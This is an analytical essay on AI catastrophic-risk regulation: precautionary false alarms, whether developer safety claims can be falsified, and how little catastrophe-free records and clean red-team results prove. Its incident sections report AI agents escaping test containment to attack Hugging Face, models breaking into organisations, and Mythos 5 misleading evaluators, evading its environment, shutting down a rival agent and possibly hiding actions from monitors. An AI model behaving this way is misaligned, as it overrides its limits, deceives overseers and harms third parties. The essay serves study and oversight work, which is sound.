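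In *Uncertainty, Catastrophic Risk, and AI Regulation* (2024), the law professor Tokson answers an earlier version of their argument. He notes that governments already act on risks they cannot calculate precisely, including pandemics and climate change. When a technology poses a more than trivial risk of catastrophe, he favours "maximin", choosing the policy whose worst outcome is least bad. He also thinks experts can estimate the risk of human extinction by breaking it into steps that have partial precedents. These precedents include AI outperforming people at particular tasks, existing systems behaving in unintended ways, and invasive species wiping out native ones.

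Estimating the probability of each step separately makes it easier to see where experts disagree, but it does not remove the uncertainty. If they put the probability of each of three steps between 5 and 50 percent, the combined probability ranges from about 0.01 to 12.5 percent. Maximin, which chooses the option with the least bad worst case, does not require a precise probability, but it gives little guidance when restricting a technology could also end badly, such as by delaying a defence against a pandemic.

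The two sides disagree less about gathering evidence. Narayanan and Kapoor also support transparency rules, incident reporting and whistleblower protections. Their objection to government restrictions is weaker against a threshold that a company chooses for its own products, although its customers still bear some of the burden.

### Eighty-eight alleged false alarms

Asbestos would be a misleading guide if regulators often acted on dangers that turned out not to exist. To investigate this, Hansen, Krayer von Krauss and Tickner (2007) collected 88 cases that critics had called false alarms in *Categorizing Mistaken False Positives in Regulation of Human and Environmental Health*. Two of them later described the results in a chapter for the European Environment Agency. They counted a case as a real false alarm only if a regulator had acted on the suspected risk and later evidence gave at least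 "high confidence" that the risk did not exist.

| Classification | Cases | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Real risk | 28 | Acid rain |
| Evidence still uncertain | 32 | Mobile phones |
| Alarm without regulation | 11 | MMR vaccine and autism |
| Critics considered only part of the risk | 7 | Nuclear power |
| Reducing one risk would raise another | 6 | Nitrites in cured meat |
| Genuine false alarm | 4 | Swine flu in 1976 |

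The other three genuine false alarms were a warning label on the sweetener saccharin, American reluctance to allow food irradiation, and a programme to plant extra maize in case a crop disease returned.

The review counts 4 false alarms among 88 cases and concludes that false alarms are "few and far between" compared with missed dangers. The count is weaker evidence for this than it looks. The cases came from critics' lists of supposed overreactions, so 4 out of 88 is not the rate at which precautionary rules turn out to be mistaken. Among the 32 cases that the reviewers classified as either real dangers or false alarms, one in eight was a false alarm. If the 32 uncertain cases were also false alarms, the share would rise to 36 out of 64, or more than half.

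The reviewers acknowledge that other researchers might classify the cases differently. Cox (2007), in *Regulatory False Positives*, objected that the reviewers used questionable criteria to label many highly uncertain risks as real. The reviewers also don't count the supposed link between the MMR vaccine and autism as a false alarm, because no regulator acted on it, even though the scare led some British parents not to vaccinate their children.

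Their warning about the uncertain cases is easier to defend. They say that critics mistook a lack of evidence of harm for evidence of safety, for example by citing studies of mobile phones that covered less than ten years of use. When they wrote, the International Agency for Research on Cancer had classified only one substance as probably not carcinogenic to humans, because that classification requires strong evidence.

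The swine flu case shows how a false alarm can do harm. In January 1976 a new strain of flu infected soldiers at Fort Dix in New Jersey, and one died. The virus resembled the one that had killed tens of millions in 1918 and 1919. President Ford decided to vaccinate the whole country after many of the scientists he consulted said it was "better to be safe than sorry", which is close to Tokson's reasoning. No epidemic came, but about 40 million people received the vaccine before officials suspended the programme because of a possible link to Guillain-Barré syndrome, a rare nerve disease. The syndrome affected about one in every 100,000 to 200,000 people vaccinated, compared with fewer than one in a million others. The government also paid $83 million in compensation.

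One member of the advisory committee suggested making the vaccine but storing it until there were clearer signs of an epidemic. The head of the Center for Disease Control thought distribution would then take too long. Even with hindsight, the reviewers do not think the decision to vaccinate everyone was obviously wrong, given what scientists knew and how many people might have died.

They suggest that false alarms may do less lasting damage than missed dangers because regulators can quickly notice overregulation. In the case of swine flu, regulators could see after one winter that the epidemic had not arrived. This argument does not apply when there is no feedback on outcomes. Like a radiation limit, an AI threshold that is too strict could stand for decades, because its supporters could always credit it with preventing a catastrophe.

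The case for rules that produce evidence is therefore stronger than the case for rules that block releases. Incident reports and outside tests could show whether a threshold is too strict or too lax. Blocking releases could reduce the evidence available. In comments quoted by the AI policy group Encode, Helen Toner of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology warned that extra barriers to release would lengthen the time when companies have advanced models that independent experts cannot examine. She added that many of the most worrying risks come from how companies use those models internally.

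## Are developers' claims of safety unfalsifiable?

Ordinary tests or incidents could refute nearly all of AI developers' safety claims, and several incidents that came to light in the summer of 2026 refuted some of them. The exception is the most important claim, that a catastrophe is unlikely.

### What "unfalsifiable" can mean

A critic who calls a safety claim unfalsifiable may mean that no observation could refute it. Suppose a company says that its model is as safe as anyone could reasonably expect. Whatever harm the model causes, the company can say that nobody could reasonably have expected the company to prevent it.

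The critic may instead mean that only the catastrophe could refute the claim. "Nobody will use this model to kill thousands of people" is falsifiable in the ordinary sense, since an attack would prove it false, but that proof would come too late to prevent the deaths.

Or the critic may mean that refuting evidence could exist but outsiders cannot see it. For example, a company may say that it monitors 99 percent of what its models do internally. Anyone with the logs could check this claim, but only the company has them.

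Developers' safety claims can be hard to refute for different reasons, which need different remedies. If nothing could refute a claim, better wording can fix that. If only insiders can check it, access to the data can let outsiders do so too. If only a catastrophe would refute it, the developer has to divide it into smaller claims that milder events could refute.

Developers usually say that the risk of a catastrophe is low rather than promise that none will happen, and a low probability is harder to refute than a promise. Suppose a developer puts the chance of a catastrophe at 1 in 1,000 a year and a critic puts it at 1 in 10. A catastrophe in the first year would not strictly contradict the developer, because events with a 1-in-1,000 chance do happen. But it would be 100 times more likely if the critic were right. Someone who had thought the developer 99 times more likely to be right than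 the critic would then consider them about equally likely to be right. A year without a catastrophe would hardly change that person's mind, because the developer gave it a 99.9 percent chance and the critic gave it 90 percent.

Nobody can do this calculation if the developer says only that the risk is "low". Collman, Rogero and Brewer, in *Existing Safety Frameworks Imply Unreasonable Confidence*, reviewed five companies' frameworks and found that none specified how much remaining risk the company would accept or how it would estimate that risk. They contrast this with NASA, which often publishes both its estimated chance of a catastrophic failure and the level at which it would stop. They expect people would dispute any number an AI company gave, and think this is largely why a company should give one.

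Their essay appeared in a series from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, and they believe that building superintelligence now would most likely end in disaster. The frameworks they read were dated between December 2023 and March 2025. OpenAI has since replaced the one they criticised, but the main text of the new framework still gives no acceptable probability.

### Herley's asymmetry

Computer security researchers faced this problem long before AI developers did. Herley (2016) argues in *Unfalsifiability of security claims* that observation can show that a system is insecure, but not that it is secure.

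Herley, a researcher at Microsoft, argues that calling a system secure means claiming that nobody will ever break into it. One break-in would prove the claim false, but years without one do not prove it true, because a break-in could still happen. He had used a six-character password at a large online shop for fifteen years without trouble. This did not show that the password was secure, nor could it refute somebody who called it insecure, since they could always say that nobody had guessed it yet.

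Let Y be the set of systems that will never be broken into, and X the set of systems with some safeguard, such as a password of at least eight characters.

- "The safeguard is sufficient" means that everything in X is also in Y. A single break-in at a system with the safeguard refutes this.
- "The safeguard is necessary" means that everything in Y is also in X. To refute this, somebody would have to find a system that is in Y but lacks the safeguard. Nobody can ever observe that a system is in Y, so no observation can refute the claim.

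Redefining security as passing a list of tests would let anyone check whether a system passes, but the claim that a system must pass those tests to avoid harm would still be irrefutable. Mathematical proofs have a similar limit because they start from assumptions about attackers. A successful attack can refute the assumption that attackers cannot do something, but no observation can refute the assumption that they can and will do something.

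A weaker claim, that a safeguard improves security, can also be hard to refute. Herley gives the example of ships with and without lifeboats. Passengers fare equally well on both unless a ship sinks, so equal outcomes on ordinary voyages do not show that lifeboats are useless. He proposes stating the conditions under which the safeguard should make a visible difference. Finding that passengers on sinking ships did no better with lifeboats than without them would refute the claim that lifeboats improve safety.

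Herley worries mainly that safeguards accumulate. Each new attack is a reason to add one, but no observation shows that an old one is unnecessary. He cites a calculation that following the usual password advice for 100 accounts would require memorising the equivalent of the first 1,362 digits of pi.

For AI, the argument about sufficiency applies mostly to developers. A company that releases a model is claiming that its safeguards are enough, and that claim can be proved false. The argument about necessity applies to anyone who says that a particular safeguard is indispensable. If a company removed its filter for biological weapons questions and no attack followed, the filter's supporters could still say that nobody had tried yet.

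In practice, developers sometimes loosen or remove safeguards as well as adding them. Anthropic's *System Card* for Claude Opus 5.5 (22 September 2026) reports a "temporarily wider safety margin" against jailbreaks, which are ways of getting a model to ignore its safeguards. Anthropic is also trying to reduce the number of harmless requests its filters block. It can count those requests, and the count could justify a narrower margin even though nothing would prove the wider one unnecessary. Herley describes what observation can justify, but companies often change their rules for other reasons. Cost and competition, for example, can lead them to remove a safeguard that no evidence has shown to be unnecessary.

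### Five kinds of safety claim

Developers' safety reports mix claims that differ greatly in how easily evidence could disprove them. The table sorts five that Anthropic made in 2026. Some compare one model with another. When Anthropic released Opus 4.8, it considered an earlier model, Mythos Preview, its most capable. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, the two are the same model, but Fable 5.1 is the version for general use and Mythos 5.1 has fewer safeguards.

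| Kind of claim | Example | What would refute it | Who could find out |
|---|---|---|---|
| The developer followed its rules | Opus 4.8 needed no new risk report, because it was no more capable than Mythos Preview | Opus 4.8 clearly outperforming Mythos Preview at a dangerous task | Anyone with access to both models |
| An ability is below a threshold | Opus 5.5 cannot replace the rare experts needed to make new biological weapons | A trial in which people without that expertise use the model to complete the experts' part of the work | Anthropic and any outsiders it allows to test the model without safeguards |
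| The safeguards are adequate | Opus 5.5's cyber safeguards are about as robust as Fable 5.1's | A jailbreak that works much more often on Opus 5.5 | Any skilled user |
| The model is contained | Anthropic's controls would probably stop a misbehaving model inside the company from causing a catastrophe | Test attacks or real incidents that repeatedly get past the controls | Anthropic, or the victims of an incident |
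| A catastrophe is unlikely | The risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment is low | Not even a catastrophe, conclusively | Everyone, but too late |

Small differences in wording can change which row a claim belongs in, or whether it belongs in the table at all. Anthropic also wrote of Opus 5.5, "We have not found evidence of a critical-severity jailbreak." This describes only a search, so it would still be true if a user found such a jailbreak the next day, though it would no longer be reassuring. The claim that the safeguards are robust is more useful because the same discovery would count against it.

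The example of following the rules depends on a claim about capability. Anthropic (2026) concluded in May that Opus 4.8 did not exceed Mythos Preview's capabilities, and that catastrophic risks from releasing it "remain low given our current mitigations". If an outsider had shown that the first conclusion was wrong, Anthropic would have lost its reason for not writing a new risk report.

Claims about thresholds often depend on evidence that only the developer has. In February 2026, Anthropic argued that Opus 4.6 could not easily automate the work of Anthropic's entry-level researchers. The company's models had already reached the top scores on most of the relevant tests, so this judgement rested mainly on a survey of 16 of its staff, according to METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*. The staff could have answered differently, which makes the claim falsifiable, but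 nobody outside the company could repeat the survey.

Anthropic used a more definite standard for Opus 5.5, writing that its internal measures did not show AI doubling the pace of development for a sustained period. A sustained doubling in those measures would refute the claim, but Anthropic takes the measurements itself.

A developer can also keep a model below a threshold by redefining it. *Anthropic 11 месяцев принимала чаты с отключёнными фильтрами биооружия* (2026) reports that Anthropic's threshold for new biological weapons used to cover models that would significantly help attackers, but now covers only those that could replace scarce human expertise. The change may be reasonable, but a model that met the old definition could now fall below the threshold.

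### The incidents of summer 2026

The Hugging Face attack lasted from 11 to 13 July 2026, and Hugging Face announced it on 16 July. OpenAI found only on 20 July that its own agents were probably responsible, according to its *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026). The agents were taking part in a test of their hacking abilities, and OpenAI believed it had isolated them. METR investigated in August and found that about 700 of some 1,200 agents had joined the attack.

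A single incident, which was not a catastrophe, refuted the assurance of containment. The victim announced the attack before OpenAI knew that its agents were involved, and OpenAI found out a week after the attack ended. The incident is therefore also evidence against assuming that OpenAI would quickly notice if its agents left a test.

On 30 July, Anthropic disclosed that its models had broken into the systems of three organisations during tests. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security practices* (2026) reports that another company had misconfigured the test environment, which gave the models internet access, another failure of containment. Anthropic had deliberately switched off the models' cyber safeguards for the tests, so the break-ins do not show how well those safeguards work for ordinary users. Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during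 cybersecurity tests* (2026) reports that the tests went back to April, so the disclosure came at least three months after the first of them.

Five days later, the UK's AI Security Institute reported that Mythos 5 had taken unauthorised actions on the internet during one of the institute's own tests. The institute had given the model internet access on purpose, so no barrier had broken, but the model had been expected to do only what the testers authorised.

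Anthropic blamed poor operational security and two faults in its models: motivated reasoning and a willingness to do harm in pursuit of a narrow task. It had described both faults in earlier system cards. If a test environment lets such a model reach the internet by mistake, the developer loses its main protection against these known faults.

In an earlier failure, from May 2025 to April 2026, Anthropic's filters against help with biological weapons did not work on the platforms where contractors rate its models' answers. *Anthropic 11 месяцев принимала чаты с отключёнными фильтрами биооружия* reports that this involved about 50,000 vetted contractors and 133 million conversations. A setting meant only for Anthropic's employees had switched off both the filters and the logging that would have revealed the problem.

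After discovering this, Anthropic used a model to search the conversations. The model flagged 1,197 as suspicious, 757 of them from Anthropic's own teams, and the company found no clear malicious use. Anthropic admitted that the discovery made it more likely that other unknown problems existed. It had not considered these platforms a source of risk in its February 2026 risk report, when the filters were still off. It later worsened its rating for help with known chemical and biological weapons, according to ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026).

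The delays probably differ because of who had a reason to look. A company whose systems come under attack has a strong reason to find out. If a filter stops working and no one exploits the failure, no one is harmed, so no outsider complains. For those eleven months, the claim that the filters were working was false and easy to refute, but outsiders had no data and Anthropic was not looking in the right place.

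### Why Anthropic's rating went from "very low" to "low"

None of these incidents refuted the claim that a catastrophe is unlikely. But Anthropic changed its own version of the claim in the summer of 2026, so evidence can at least lead a developer to revise it.

Anthropic had described the risk of misaligned autonomous actions by its models in nearly the same words for a year. Its *2025 Pilot Risk Report* (2025) put the risk from Claude Opus 4 at "very low, but not completely negligible". In February 2026, Anthropic called the equivalent risk from Opus 4.6 "very low but not negligible". From Mythos Preview onwards, it rated the risk "very low, but higher than" for earlier models. The blogger thezvi traces this wording through several releases in *Claude Opus 4.8*. On 24 July, Anthropic wrote in its *System Card* (2026) for Opus 5 that it had rated the risk from Fable 5 "very low" and that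 Opus 5 showed nothing newly concerning.

Anthropic changed the rating to "low" on 14 August, in its *Risk Report* (2026), which assessed Mythos 5 and an unreleased model. The rating was still "low" when Anthropic released Opus 5.5 on 22 September, but nothing about Opus 5.5 had caused the change. Opus 5.5 actually achieved the best score so far on Anthropic's main automated test of alignment, according to *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (2026).

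Anthropic raised its risk assessment by one level mainly because of what Mythos 5 did in tests, according to ITmedia's *Mythos 5が「手段を選ばず」「人間を欺き」「競合排除」 AnthropicはフロンティアAIのリスク評価を1段階引き上げ*. The model misled evaluators about the quality of its work and tried to get round the limits of its test environment. When several agents shared a workspace and competed for resources, it shut down a rival. Anthropic was also more concerned than before that models might hide their actions from its monitors. Testers had designed these artificial situations to bring out bad behaviour, so the results tell us what the model can do under pressure, but much less about how often it would do so in normal use.

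A model can have better test scores than its predecessor and still get a worse rating, because the rating also depends on how well the model could act unnoticed and on whether Anthropic's controls would stop it. Good scores are weak evidence if a model can tell that it is being tested and behaves better as a result. *Construct validity of Claude Opus 4.8's system card* raises this objection to the "very low" rating for Opus 4.8, and adds that Anthropic relied on AI judges very similar to the model they were judging. The essay claims that Anthropic's reassurance went further than its evidence, not that Opus 4.8 is unsafe.

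The change counts against the idea that Anthropic would call the risk "very low" whatever happened. But readers can't tell from the two labels whether the company now thinks a catastrophe is twice as likely as before or a hundred times. Changing a rating after seeing the results is also easier than committing beforehand to which results would change it.

### How much can outsiders check?

Chaudhury's *From Claim to Check*, presented at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026, examined 61 claims about performance, safety and reliability from 16 public documents by 12 AI developers. Chaudhury scored each claim on six points to judge whether a reader could reproduce it using only what the developer had released alongside it. Only 21 percent, or about 13 claims, were directly verifiable. The usual obstacles were ambiguous wording, incomplete descriptions of the test, and lack of access to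 what the developer had used to run it.

Chaudhury describes the audit as a proof of concept, so the figure is preliminary. Even if the 61 claims were a random sample, the true share could plausibly be anywhere from roughly 13 to 33 percent because of sampling error. The scoring system was also custom-made, and another might set a different threshold. Most importantly, a claim that readers cannot verify may still be true, and outside testers with private access may have confirmed it.

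A larger audit found a similar weakness. In *From Claims to Compliance*, Mahule graded 412 claims from 68 Hugging Face model descriptions and 24 reports from HELM, a project that compares language models. About 38 percent of all claims were well supported, compared with 26 percent of the safety claims. "Well supported" is a different standard from "directly verifiable", so the two audits' percentages are not comparable.

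*NeurIPS Should Require Reproducibility Standards for Frontier AI Safety Claims* (Vishwarupe, Flechais and colleagues, 2026) argues that the most important claims tend to be the hardest to check. Researchers who report a score on a standard image-recognition test normally release their code and use test images that others have. But a developer who reports that outside experts found no dangerous increase in someone's ability to make a weapon almost never publishes the procedure or the reason for its cut-off.

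Some of this secrecy is justified, but ambiguous wording protects nobody, and Chaudhury found that it was one of the most common problems.

### Are predictions of doom unfalsifiable too?

Some critics also call predictions of AI disaster unfalsifiable. Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025) do so in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, a response to Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. The book argues that developers cannot control through training which goals an AI system ends up with, so a system far more capable than people would have alien goals and would kill everyone as a side effect of pursuing them. Barnett and colleagues founded the AI company Mechanize and have a stake in the question, since critics have told them that their work will destroy the world.

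Barnett and colleagues ask that a theory about how training works should make predictions about existing systems. They do not demand an example of a superintelligent system that has turned on people. Yudkowsky and Soares offer six kinds of example, including a model that resorted to blackmail in a test, a chatbot that praised Hitler, and others that encouraged users' delusions. Barnett and colleagues reply that people do all these things, so the examples fit human-like motives better than alien ones.

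Barnett and colleagues also object that good behaviour never seems to count against the theory. Yudkowsky and Soares say that a friendly manner reveals little about a model's goals, because developers train it to seem friendly. Barnett and colleagues compare this to suspecting that a co-worker who brings home-made cookies to the office plans to poison everyone. They argue that this is possible, but that there is no reason to believe it without specific evidence.

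On the Effective Altruism Forum, where the essay also appeared, one reader objected that some dangers would not show up until models became very capable, so their absence now is what the theory predicts. The same reader complained that when researchers produce worrying behaviour in an experiment, people dismiss the experiment as artificial. Another reader thought the dispute over "alien" goals was a distraction, because a superintelligent human with selfish goals would be dangerous too.

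Barnett and colleagues are right that neither friendly nor hostile behaviour supports a theory that is equally compatible with both. Their cookie comparison is less convincing. People can dismiss the poisoning theory because they know from long experience that colleagues rarely poison anybody, but nobody has such experience of superintelligent systems.

The book's prediction is also falsifiable in principle. It would be wrong if somebody built a superintelligence with present methods and everyone survived. But nobody can run this test safely, and much the same problem applies to a developer's promise that no catastrophe will happen. The further claim that only a halt to development can prevent disaster is a claim of necessity, so Herley's argument applies to it directly.

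Barnett and colleagues predict that AI will pass through many intermediate levels of ability, at which developers will notice problems and fix them, as carmakers and aircraft manufacturers have done. A disaster with no earlier signs of trouble in weaker systems would refute this prediction.

Both sides can explain the Hugging Face attack after the fact, so it does not settle the argument. METR concluded that the agents were mainly trying to find out how the test was scored. This resembles reward hacking, in which a model gets a good score without doing the task as intended, and Barnett and colleagues accept reward hacking as a real risk. But Yudkowsky and Soares could answer that agents willing to attack another company for such a small purpose are just what they warned about. Finding out which side is right would require both to predict what the next models will do.

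### Making a claim that could fail

A developer can make its safety claims falsifiable by naming the results that would refute them. For example, a developer that claims its internal monitoring is good enough could let an outside team attempt 100 acts of sabotage without warning, and promise to withdraw the claim if the monitors missed more than five. The conditions have to be definite. Herley gives "a sufficiently motivated attacker" as an example of a condition that is too vague, because nobody could show convincingly that it had been met.

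No single test could refute the claim that a catastrophe is unlikely, so a developer has to divide it into steps, as a safety case does. Anthropic's August report has much the same structure, with eight main claims about misalignment. The first is that its models are unlikely to have strong abilities to act covertly. Another is that severe undetected misalignment is very unlikely. This claim has four supporting claims, based on experience with earlier models, experiments with deliberately harmful training, the training these models received, and tests of the finished models.

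*Making sense of the misalignment risk model* explains how Anthropic's claims combine. The risk from each type of misalignment is the product of three terms, which are roughly the chance that it exists, the chance that it would lead to severe harm, and the chance that safeguards would not prevent that harm. To take invented figures, if these are 10, 1 and 10 percent, the overall risk is

0.10 × 0.01 × 0.10 = 0.0001, or 1 in 10,000.

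If several containment failures showed that the last figure should be 50 percent, the estimated risk of a catastrophe would rise to 5 in 10,000, even if the failures hurt nobody. The essay also finds that Anthropic gives no rating for one of the terms, the severity if an undetected misalignment affected a model's behaviour in general.

Multiplying the steps works only if they are independent or the developer accounts for the links between them. A model that could hide harmful goals from tests might also be good at evading monitors, so the last two safeguards could fail together. Anthropic's seventh claim, that it has thought of enough ways for things to go wrong, is the hardest to support. Herley's argument implies that no list of attacks could confirm this claim, although an attack nobody had considered could refute it.

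Dividing the argument also helps reviewers. METR's *Sabotage Risk Report Opus 4.6 Review* (2026) sets out Anthropic's claims and the ways the model might cause harm, including by sabotaging research at other AI developers and decisions within major governments. The reviewers could then dispute one step without rejecting the whole conclusion.

How much reviewers can achieve depends on what they are allowed to see and publish. Anthropic showed METR the passages it had removed from the public version of its 2025 pilot report, and asked whether removing them was appropriate. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) covers the August 2026 report and is based only on Anthropic's internal version. The company had the right to redact the review or veto its publication. It made no redactions, and the reviewers changed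 none of their conclusions. A veto still makes a favourable review less informative, because the company could have blocked an unfavourable one.

Anthropic also gave Mythos 5 access to internal documents and published the model's review of the report. The review described the report as mostly candid but criticized Anthropic for leaving out the most informative incident, and the company called the criticism fair. A review by the developer's own model is hardly independent, but outsiders learned from it that something was missing. The blogger thezvi, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, praised the company for revealing alarming facts it could have withheld, on the assumption that it was not silently omitting the worst.

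Vishwarupe and colleagues propose a rule for evidence that is too dangerous to publish. Researchers who can show the evidence to reviewers in confidence could still make a strong claim, with some qualifications. Researchers who cannot show it to anyone would have to weaken the claim, and could not use it to argue that a model is below a threshold or ready for release. The rule would apply only to papers submitted to one scientific conference, so it would not affect a company's own system cards. Jurkovic and colleagues expect different terms for METR's future reviews of Anthropic. Anthropic has since announced greater access for independent evaluators.

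## How much does a record without catastrophe prove?

By December 2026, about 3.7 years after OpenAI released GPT-4, nobody had recorded an AI catastrophe. This makes very frequent catastrophes unlikely, but it hardly helps distinguish a risk of 1 in 100 a year from one of 1 in 10,000. A clean test result can prove much more if the harm would show up fairly often in the test and the testers could find it.

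### The rule of three

Suppose catastrophes happen at random, at a constant average rate of λ per year, and that one catastrophe does not affect the chance of another. The probability of none in T years is then

e^(−λT),

where e is about 2.718. An upper bound on the rate is the value of λ at which a record this quiet would have only a 5 percent chance of occurring:

e^(−λT) = 0.05

λT = −ln 0.05 ≈ 3

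λ ≈ 3/T.

By the rule of three, if no catastrophe has happened in T years, the 95 percent upper bound on the annual rate is about 3/T. If the true rate were higher, fewer than 5 percent of records of this length would contain no catastrophe.

For the period since GPT-4's release, the bound is 3 ÷ 3.7, or about 0.8 catastrophes a year. By the usual statistical standard, the record is therefore compatible with an average of one catastrophe every 15 months. Anyone who thinks the risk is far lower must have other reasons. Lowering the bound to 1 in 10,000 a year would take 3 ÷ 0.0001 = 30,000 years without a catastrophe.

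Testing for a low rate of AI catastrophe is in one respect easier than counting cancers from low-dose radiation. A radiation study needs 100 times as many people to detect the effect of a dose ten times smaller, because the extra cancers must be distinguished from those with other causes. Testing for a catastrophe rate ten times lower takes only ten times as many years, because there are no ordinary AI catastrophes to confuse with the ones being counted. But researchers have to wait for those years to pass, whereas they can enlarge a radiation study by recruiting more people.

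### Comparing two rates

Bayes' rule shows how much the quiet years should change somebody's mind:

odds afterwards = odds beforehand × likelihood ratio.

The odds are the probability of one hypothesis divided by the probability of the other. The likelihood ratio is the probability of the evidence if the first hypothesis is true, divided by its probability if the second is true. If the likelihood ratio is 1, the evidence doesn't change the odds.

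Suppose a critic puts the rate of catastrophe at 1 in 100 a year and a developer puts it at 1 in 10,000. Their chances of 3.7 quiet years are

critic: e^(−0.01 × 3.7) = 0.9637

developer: e^(−0.0001 × 3.7) = 0.9996.

The likelihood ratio is 0.9637 ÷ 0.9996, or about 0.96. Someone who started with even odds would now give the critic's estimate a probability of 0.96 ÷ 1.96, or 49 percent. Lowering that probability to 5 percent would take about 300 years without a catastrophe.

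The same calculation for other rates shows what the record can do. Each row compares a higher rate with 1 in 10,000 a year.

| Higher rate | Chance of 3.7 quiet years | Probability of the higher rate, starting from 50% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 a year | 2.5% | 2.4% |
| 1 in 10 years | 69% | 41% |
| 1 in 100 years | 96% | 49% |
| 1 in 1,000 years | 99.6% | 49.9% |

Anyone who expected a catastrophe every year from 2023 was very probably wrong. The record is weak evidence against an estimate of one per decade, and almost no evidence against lower estimates.

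### Why testing cannot show very high reliability

Engineers faced the same problem when computers began to control aircraft. A common requirement for critical aircraft systems is fewer than one catastrophic failure in a billion hours. *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993) points out that this strictness is reasonable. Even at that rate, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft would have about a one in ten chance of at least one such failure over 30 years.

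They consider a program that has run for t₀ hours without failing, and an observer who started with no idea of its failure rate. The probability that the program will run for at least another t hours is

t₀ ÷ (t₀ + t).

If t equals t₀, this probability is one half, so the program must already have run for a billion hours, or about 114,000 years, to have an even chance of running for another billion.

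Applied to AI, the formula gives a 3.7 ÷ 4.7, or 79 percent, chance of another year without a catastrophe. Many people would find a 21 percent risk for next year far too high, but that judgment would rest on beliefs that don't come from the record. Littlewood and Strigini make the same point about software. An observer who wants an even chance that a program will run for a million hours without failing, but will test it for only a thousand, essentially has to believe in the million hours before the test begins.

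Testing many copies of a system at once shortens the wait for a rare failure, but the wait can still be impractically long. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, NASA researchers Butler and Finelli (1993) consider a system with a one in a billion chance of failing during a ten-hour flight. With one copy, the first failure would take more than a million years on average. With 10,000 copies, it would still take 114 years, and the cost of such systems rarely allows testing more than ten.

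It is cheaper to test the parts separately and calculate the reliability of the whole. Suppose two versions of a program, written by different teams, each fail once in 100,000 hours. If they fail independently, both will fail in the same hour only once in 10 billion hours. But if they actually fail together once in 10 million hours, a 100-year test would probably show no joint failures, and engineers who assumed independence might conclude that the system was about 1,000 times more reliable than it is.

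In an experiment described by Butler and Finelli, Knight and Leveson ran 27 versions of a program on a million inputs. The versions failed together much more often than they would have if their failures were independent. Littlewood and Strigini suggest that one reason is that some inputs are hard for every version. AI safeguards may have the same weakness if a disguised request that gets past the model also tends to get past the filter that checks its answers.

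In other kinds of engineering, there can be good reasons to trust a new design before it has a long record. Engineers can design a bridge to carry much heavier traffic than it ever will. Software has no equivalent margin, because it usually fails on particular combinations of inputs rather than under measurable strain. According to *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, the international safety standard IEC 61508 also recognises that testing can hardly demonstrate ultra-high reliability.

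Littlewood and Strigini's more practical suggestion is to design the surrounding system so that the software doesn't need to be so reliable. Under British guidelines for nuclear power, engineers were to assume that safety-critical software would fail at least once in every 10,000 times it was needed, so they also had to provide separate safety mechanisms. For AI, the equivalent would be defences that still work when a model's safeguards fail, such as screening orders for synthetic DNA.

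### New models and growing use

The rule of three assumes a constant failure rate, which is a poor assumption for AI. Butler and Finelli note that a system whose failure rate changes over time needs even more testing than one with a constant rate.

The 3.7 years also cover many different models. OpenAI began releasing GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, so by December its record was only about three months long. The bound for Astra alone was therefore 3 ÷ 0.25, or 12 catastrophes a year. The earlier years are reassuring about Astra only if it is no more dangerous than its predecessors, which we can't establish from the earlier record.

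A developer might answer that its methods have worked every time so far. Littlewood and Strigini give a formula for this too. If a method has succeeded in all of n attempts, and the observer began with no opinion about it, the probability that it will succeed next time is

(n + 1) ÷ (n + 2).

After ten releases without a catastrophe, Laplace's rule of succession gives an 11/12 probability that the next release will also avoid one, which leaves about an 8 percent chance that it will cause one. The formula is probably optimistic, since it treats the next product as similar to the earlier ones and nobody has a good measure of how similar two pieces of software are.

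Growth in use also reduces the value of the early years. Suppose the risk is proportional to use, and that use has doubled every year. The total use over 3.7 years would then equal only about 1.3 years at today's level:

(1 − 2^(−3.7)) ÷ ln 2 ≈ 1.3.

The upper bound at today's level of use would rise from 0.8 to more than 2 catastrophes a year. If the doubling continued, AI would be used more next year than in the whole period since GPT-4's release.

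This matters most for accidents that any user could set off. For deliberate attacks, the strength of the evidence depends on the number of serious attempts, which nobody knows. If there have been very few, the years without a catastrophe are even weaker evidence of safety than the calculations above suggest.

### Clean test results

Developers can gather evidence faster by sending a model thousands of dangerous requests than by waiting for someone to attack. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) applies the rule of three to this kind of testing, known as red-teaming, in which testers try to make a model misbehave. Kaur credits the rule to a 1983 medical paper by Hanley and Lippman-Hand.

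For an AI model, the number of test prompts takes the place of the number of years. AdvBench, a widely cited test, has 520 prompts. If a model gives no harmful answers to them, the 95 percent upper bound on its rate of harmful answers is 0.57 percent, or about 1 in 174. At that upper bound, a million similar requests from users would produce about 5,700 harmful answers.

Kaur defines a test's "evidential ceiling" as the largest factor by which a single result can change the odds, given a fixed budget for testing. For a clean result on n prompts, comparing a harm rate of p with a rate half as high, the likelihood ratio is

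[(1 − p) ÷ (1 − p/2)]ⁿ.

The table applies this to harms of different frequencies. The last column comes from Kaur's example of a regulator who starts with even odds and considers releasing an unsafe model 100 times as bad as an unnecessary delay. This regulator would need a likelihood ratio of 0.01.

| Higher harm rate | Likelihood ratio after 520 clean prompts | Probability of the higher rate, starting from 50% | Clean prompts the regulator needs |
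|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 0.07 | 7% | 914 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 0.77 | 44% | 9,203 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.97 | 49% | 92,096 |

A model that gives a harmful answer to 1 prompt in 100 should give about five in the test, so finding none is strong evidence against that rate. At 1 in 10,000, the expected number is 0.05, so a clean result is likely whether or not the rate is that high. Kaur calculates that with a budget of 100,000 prompts, no clean result could even halve the odds for a harm rarer than about 14 in a million. Kaur does not claim that help with any particular weapon is that rare, because nobody has measured these rates well.

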